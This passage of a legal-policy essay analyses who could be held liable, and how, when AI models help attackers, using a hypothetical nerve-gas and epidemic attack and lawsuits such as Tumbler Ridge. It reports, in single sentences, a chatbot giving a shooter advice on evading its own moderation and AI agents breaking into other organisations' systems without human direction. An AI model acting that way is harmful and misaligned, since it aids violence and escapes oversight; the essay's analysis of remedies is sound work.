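Hospital records and death certificates would prove the harm at the station. An epidemic would also cause many losses that courts are reluctant to compensate, such as a failed business or a city's bill for emergency care. Public bodies have had trouble with similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health.

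Duty is harder to establish because American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty to warn", which it says applies to serious threats against a readily identifiable person. Even if courts extended this exception to chatbots, it might not help the families, because nobody can identify the people who will pass through a station next month.

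The families would do better to argue that the developer itself created the danger by releasing a model with weak safeguards that it knew could help with nerve agents. The developer's own tests would then be the main evidence.

People harmed by misuse could also claim that the model was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a seller can owe compensation even if it was careful. But courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will extend the rule to language models. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Florida let such a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, the case settled before an appeal court could review the ruling.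 OpenAI is now contesting the same point in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

European victims may find it easier to obtain a remedy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

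### Did the model make the difference?

An American court would ask whether the attack would probably have failed, or killed fewer people, without the model. In the hypothetical four-step biological attack, the model raised a lone novice's chance of success from 0.02% to 0.2%. Nine in ten successful novices would therefore have failed without it, which is strong evidence for the victims. The model raised a skilled group's chance only from 7.2% to 9%, so only one in five successful groups would have failed without it. Every claim over a skilled group's attack could then fail, because each attack would probably have succeeded anyway, and the developer would pay nothing even for the one in five that its model caused.

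If courts had only averages for how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, they could hold the developer liable only if the model more than doubled that chance. Active Site estimates that novices in the laboratory were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed with a model. That would not be enough, because only about 29% of their successes would be attributable to the model.

The attacker's conversations may be better evidence than averages, because they show what the attacker asked and how the model responded. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the release of the shooter's chats with most redactions removed. Both sides rely on the chats. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.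 Those refusals do not settle the matter, since one useful answer could be enough. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026) cites an earlier report that ChatGPT gave her instructions for avoiding OpenAI's moderation and 3D-printing a gun.

OpenAI also says that she announced a switch to another AI tool and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. An attacker who moves between models may leave part of the evidence with each company, and one who uses a downloaded model may leave no evidence with any company.

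Companies can also argue that the harm had causes that existed before the user's conversations with the model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI made this argument in a case over a teenager's death. A terrorist's long-standing intention to kill would support a similar defence, but it wouldn't explain how the terrorist was able to make nerve gas.

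### The attacker's own crime

A careless person or company may not be liable for an injury if someone else's deliberate crime led to it. OpenAI argues in the Florida State cases that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. But American courts often make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that had tested whether its model could help with chemical weapons would struggle to argue that a chemical attack was unforeseeable.

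The developer's knowledge of that particular danger would matter. According to Daily Journal, Judge Richard Seeborg noted in a lawsuit over a murder-suicide that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others. He ruled only that the federal case need not wait for a related state case. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents developers from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

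Deciding which court should hear a case can take months. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. After an epidemic, victims in dozens of countries could face the same dispute.

### Can the developer pay?

If a court awarded $5 million for each death at the station and $1 million for each injury, the total would be $900 million, which a leading developer could probably pay. At the same rate, damages for the deaths in an epidemic that killed a million people would be $5 trillion. A company worth $500 billion could cover at most a tenth of that, and it would be worth far less once investors learned of its model's role.

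Under current American law, the station claim would most likely fail on duty or causation, unless the conversations showed that the model had solved a problem the attacker could not. Even if the epidemic claim succeeded on every legal point, most families might still receive almost nothing.

### Remedies other than money

Under the UN Guiding Principles, remedy can include apology, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment of those responsible and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. Survivors of the station attack might need decades of treatment for nerve damage. They might also want an honest account of what information the attacker got from the model, and proof that the developer had fixed the flaw. OpenAI's chief executive apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police, but the company denies in court that the law required it to.

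A court can also order a company to change its conduct. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks an injunction instead of damages. It mainly concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems without human direction, but an order to improve safeguards could also reduce misuse. Such an order can protect people whom nobody can yet identify as victims. However, California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property.

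A company that contributed to a harm, rather than merely being linked to it, can provide a remedy itself or cooperate in a legitimate process that provides one, such as a court case or a compensation fund. Contribution does not require proof that the attack would have failed without the model. Under human rights standards, a developer that gave the skilled group substantial help could therefore owe the victims a remedy even if they lost in court, but they would have no way to enforce that obligation.

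### Three answers to untraceable harm

Other industries have faced harms that ordinary lawsuits could not handle.

| Approach | Problem it solves | What it would need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market-share liability | Victims cannot tell which company's product hurt them | Proof that some company's model mattered, and a fair way to compare companies |
| Strict, capped liability with pooled insurance | Victims struggle to prove carelessness, and one company cannot pay alone | A list of covered developers, willing insurers and a test for AI-assisted attacks |
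| Compensation fund | Lawsuits are slow, costly and uncertain | A steady source of money and simple rules on who can claim |

From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer years later, when nobody could tell which of roughly 200 companies had made the pills. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let a victim sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each paid in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

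Market-share liability suited DES because the companies had sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in both ability and safeguards. New York's highest court refused in 2001 to apply it to handguns used in crimes, partly because guns are not interchangeable. For AI, courts might divide liability by risk instead of sales. Suppose one developer has 80% of users and safeguards that fail 1% of the time, while another has 20% of users and safeguards that fail 10% of the time. If both developers' users are equally likely to be attackers, the smaller company accounts for about 71% of the dangerous answers, but it would bear only 20% of the liability if courts divided it by sales. Courts would need comparable, independent tests of both models to make this calculation.

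Nuclear law deals better with the difficulty of proving fault. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators give up many of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The operators buy as much private insurance as they can get, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a second layer of cover. But the Act caps liability at the total of the two layers, roughly $16 billion. If an epidemic killed a million people, that would come to $16,000 per death. There are also fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute more to build a pool of that size.

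A fund can pay people without anyone winning a lawsuit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government paid about $7 billion of taxpayers' money to the injured and the families of the dead, who in return gave up their right to sue the airlines. Another American fund compensates people injured by vaccines, using a tax on each dose. A similar levy on frontier developers could pay victims of AI misuse. The simplest rule would be to compensate victims of any mass-casualty attack, so that they would not have to prove that AI played a part. But developers would object to paying for attacks that had nothing to do with them, and a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same.

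### The "Catastrophic Liability" proposal

All these schemes would work better if outsiders could find out how careful a developer had been. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should keep detailed safety records, starting before training, of the abilities and risks they expected, what their tests found, and why they accepted particular trade-offs. Developers would also let auditors examine models during development, and would pause to reassess when an unexpected ability appeared.

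In court, these records could show whether a company had taken reasonable care. Following industry practice is not always enough. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio. Most tugs lacked one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary guidance can already carry legal weight. For example, NIST suggests having a plan to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risks, and they argue that a developer without such a plan is liable for damage that follows. That probably overstates the law, because a court could treat the guidance as evidence without treating it as binding, and victims would still have to show that a plan would have prevented their injuries.

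The proposal also draws on a rule that keeps nuclear operators liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. This answers the argument that only the attacker is to blame. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot because it has to serve millions of strangers and cannot keep them out, as a nuclear plant can. Courts would need some standard for adequate safeguards, perhaps based on how long a skilled red team takes to defeat them.

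Kierans and colleagues expect good records to reduce careful companies' legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. They propose that federal officials certify companies' practices, and suggest that a cap on liability could persuade developers to take part. The Tumbler Ridge cases show why companies might prefer to write less down. One of the plaintiffs' most damaging allegations is that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and others overruled them, though OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of who made the decision. If record-keeping is voluntary, companies may therefore leave out the evidence that victims most need. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU abandoned in 2025, would have partly solved this problem for high-risk AI systems. If a company refused a court's order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that the company had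 broken its duty of care.

### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows. If the $5 trillion epidemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $500 million a year. A developer that can lose at most $500 billion faces an expected loss of only $50 million a year. It would save money by rejecting a safeguard that cost $100 million a year and removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm.

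In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using smaller cases to charge developers for catastrophic risk. When a model causes a harm the company can pay for, and the incident shows that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example, the part of the risk that ordinary damages would not cover is $450 million a year. If five related cases reached court each year, each would add $90 million in punitive damages. The developer would then have a reason to buy the safeguard before any catastrophe.

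The charge could be no more accurate than the estimate of the catastrophe's probability, and a jury would have no better evidence for that estimate than the developer's own assessors had. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. A $90 million charge would therefore usually require at least $10 million in ordinary damages. If no smaller incidents occurred before the catastrophe, the developer would never face the charge.

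### Open models and other people's crimes

Heavy liability could stop even universities that earn nothing from downloadable models from releasing them. A publisher cannot monitor private users or recall its model, so insurers might refuse to cover the publisher at any price. The EU's revised directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but may leave victims with nobody to sue. Kierans and colleagues would hold publishers responsible for "predictably risky capabilities". That seems a fair compromise if the publisher has to test what skilled users could make the model do after removing its safeguards.

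The broader objection that companies should not pay for other people's crimes is much weaker when a developer knew that its model could supply the one skill most attackers lack and released it without an affordable safeguard. Liability then punishes the company for its own conduct. People accept this objection for some other products. Few would expect a carmaker to compensate the victims of a bank robbery because the robbers drove away, and in 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal use of their products.

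### What can be arranged before release?

Governments could require developers to buy insurance before releasing a dangerous model. An insurer might then inspect the safeguards and charge careless companies more. But if a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an attack would cost $2 billion or $5 trillion. Insurance is therefore better suited to the station attack than to the epidemic.

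Developers can also decide in advance what evidence to keep. Victims' experts would need the attacker's conversations, the test results, and a copy of the exact model the attacker used, so they could ask it the same questions. A developer could preserve conversations from accounts it has banned for suspected violence without keeping everyone's indefinitely, which would endanger the privacy of millions of innocent users.

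An incident response plan should specify who decides whether to call the police, how quickly, and on what evidence. OpenAI says that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The plan should also include steps beyond closing an account, which does little if the person can open another in minutes. OpenAI says that it did not learn of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account until after the attack.

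Public defences can reduce the damage even when nobody can trace the attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides them into measures that discourage harmful use, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on essential services, its examples of the last kind are compensation schemes, backup systems and rapid repair plans. Developers could help pay for these, and for disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment, before releasing a model that increases the danger. Better defences might also make it safer to publish some models openly.

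After mass deaths, compensation could pay for survivors' care and keep bereaved families in their homes, but it could not help the dead. In an epidemic, some relatives entitled to claim would also have died, and money could not quickly replace nurses who had died. Spending money earlier on detecting the outbreak could prevent some of these deaths.
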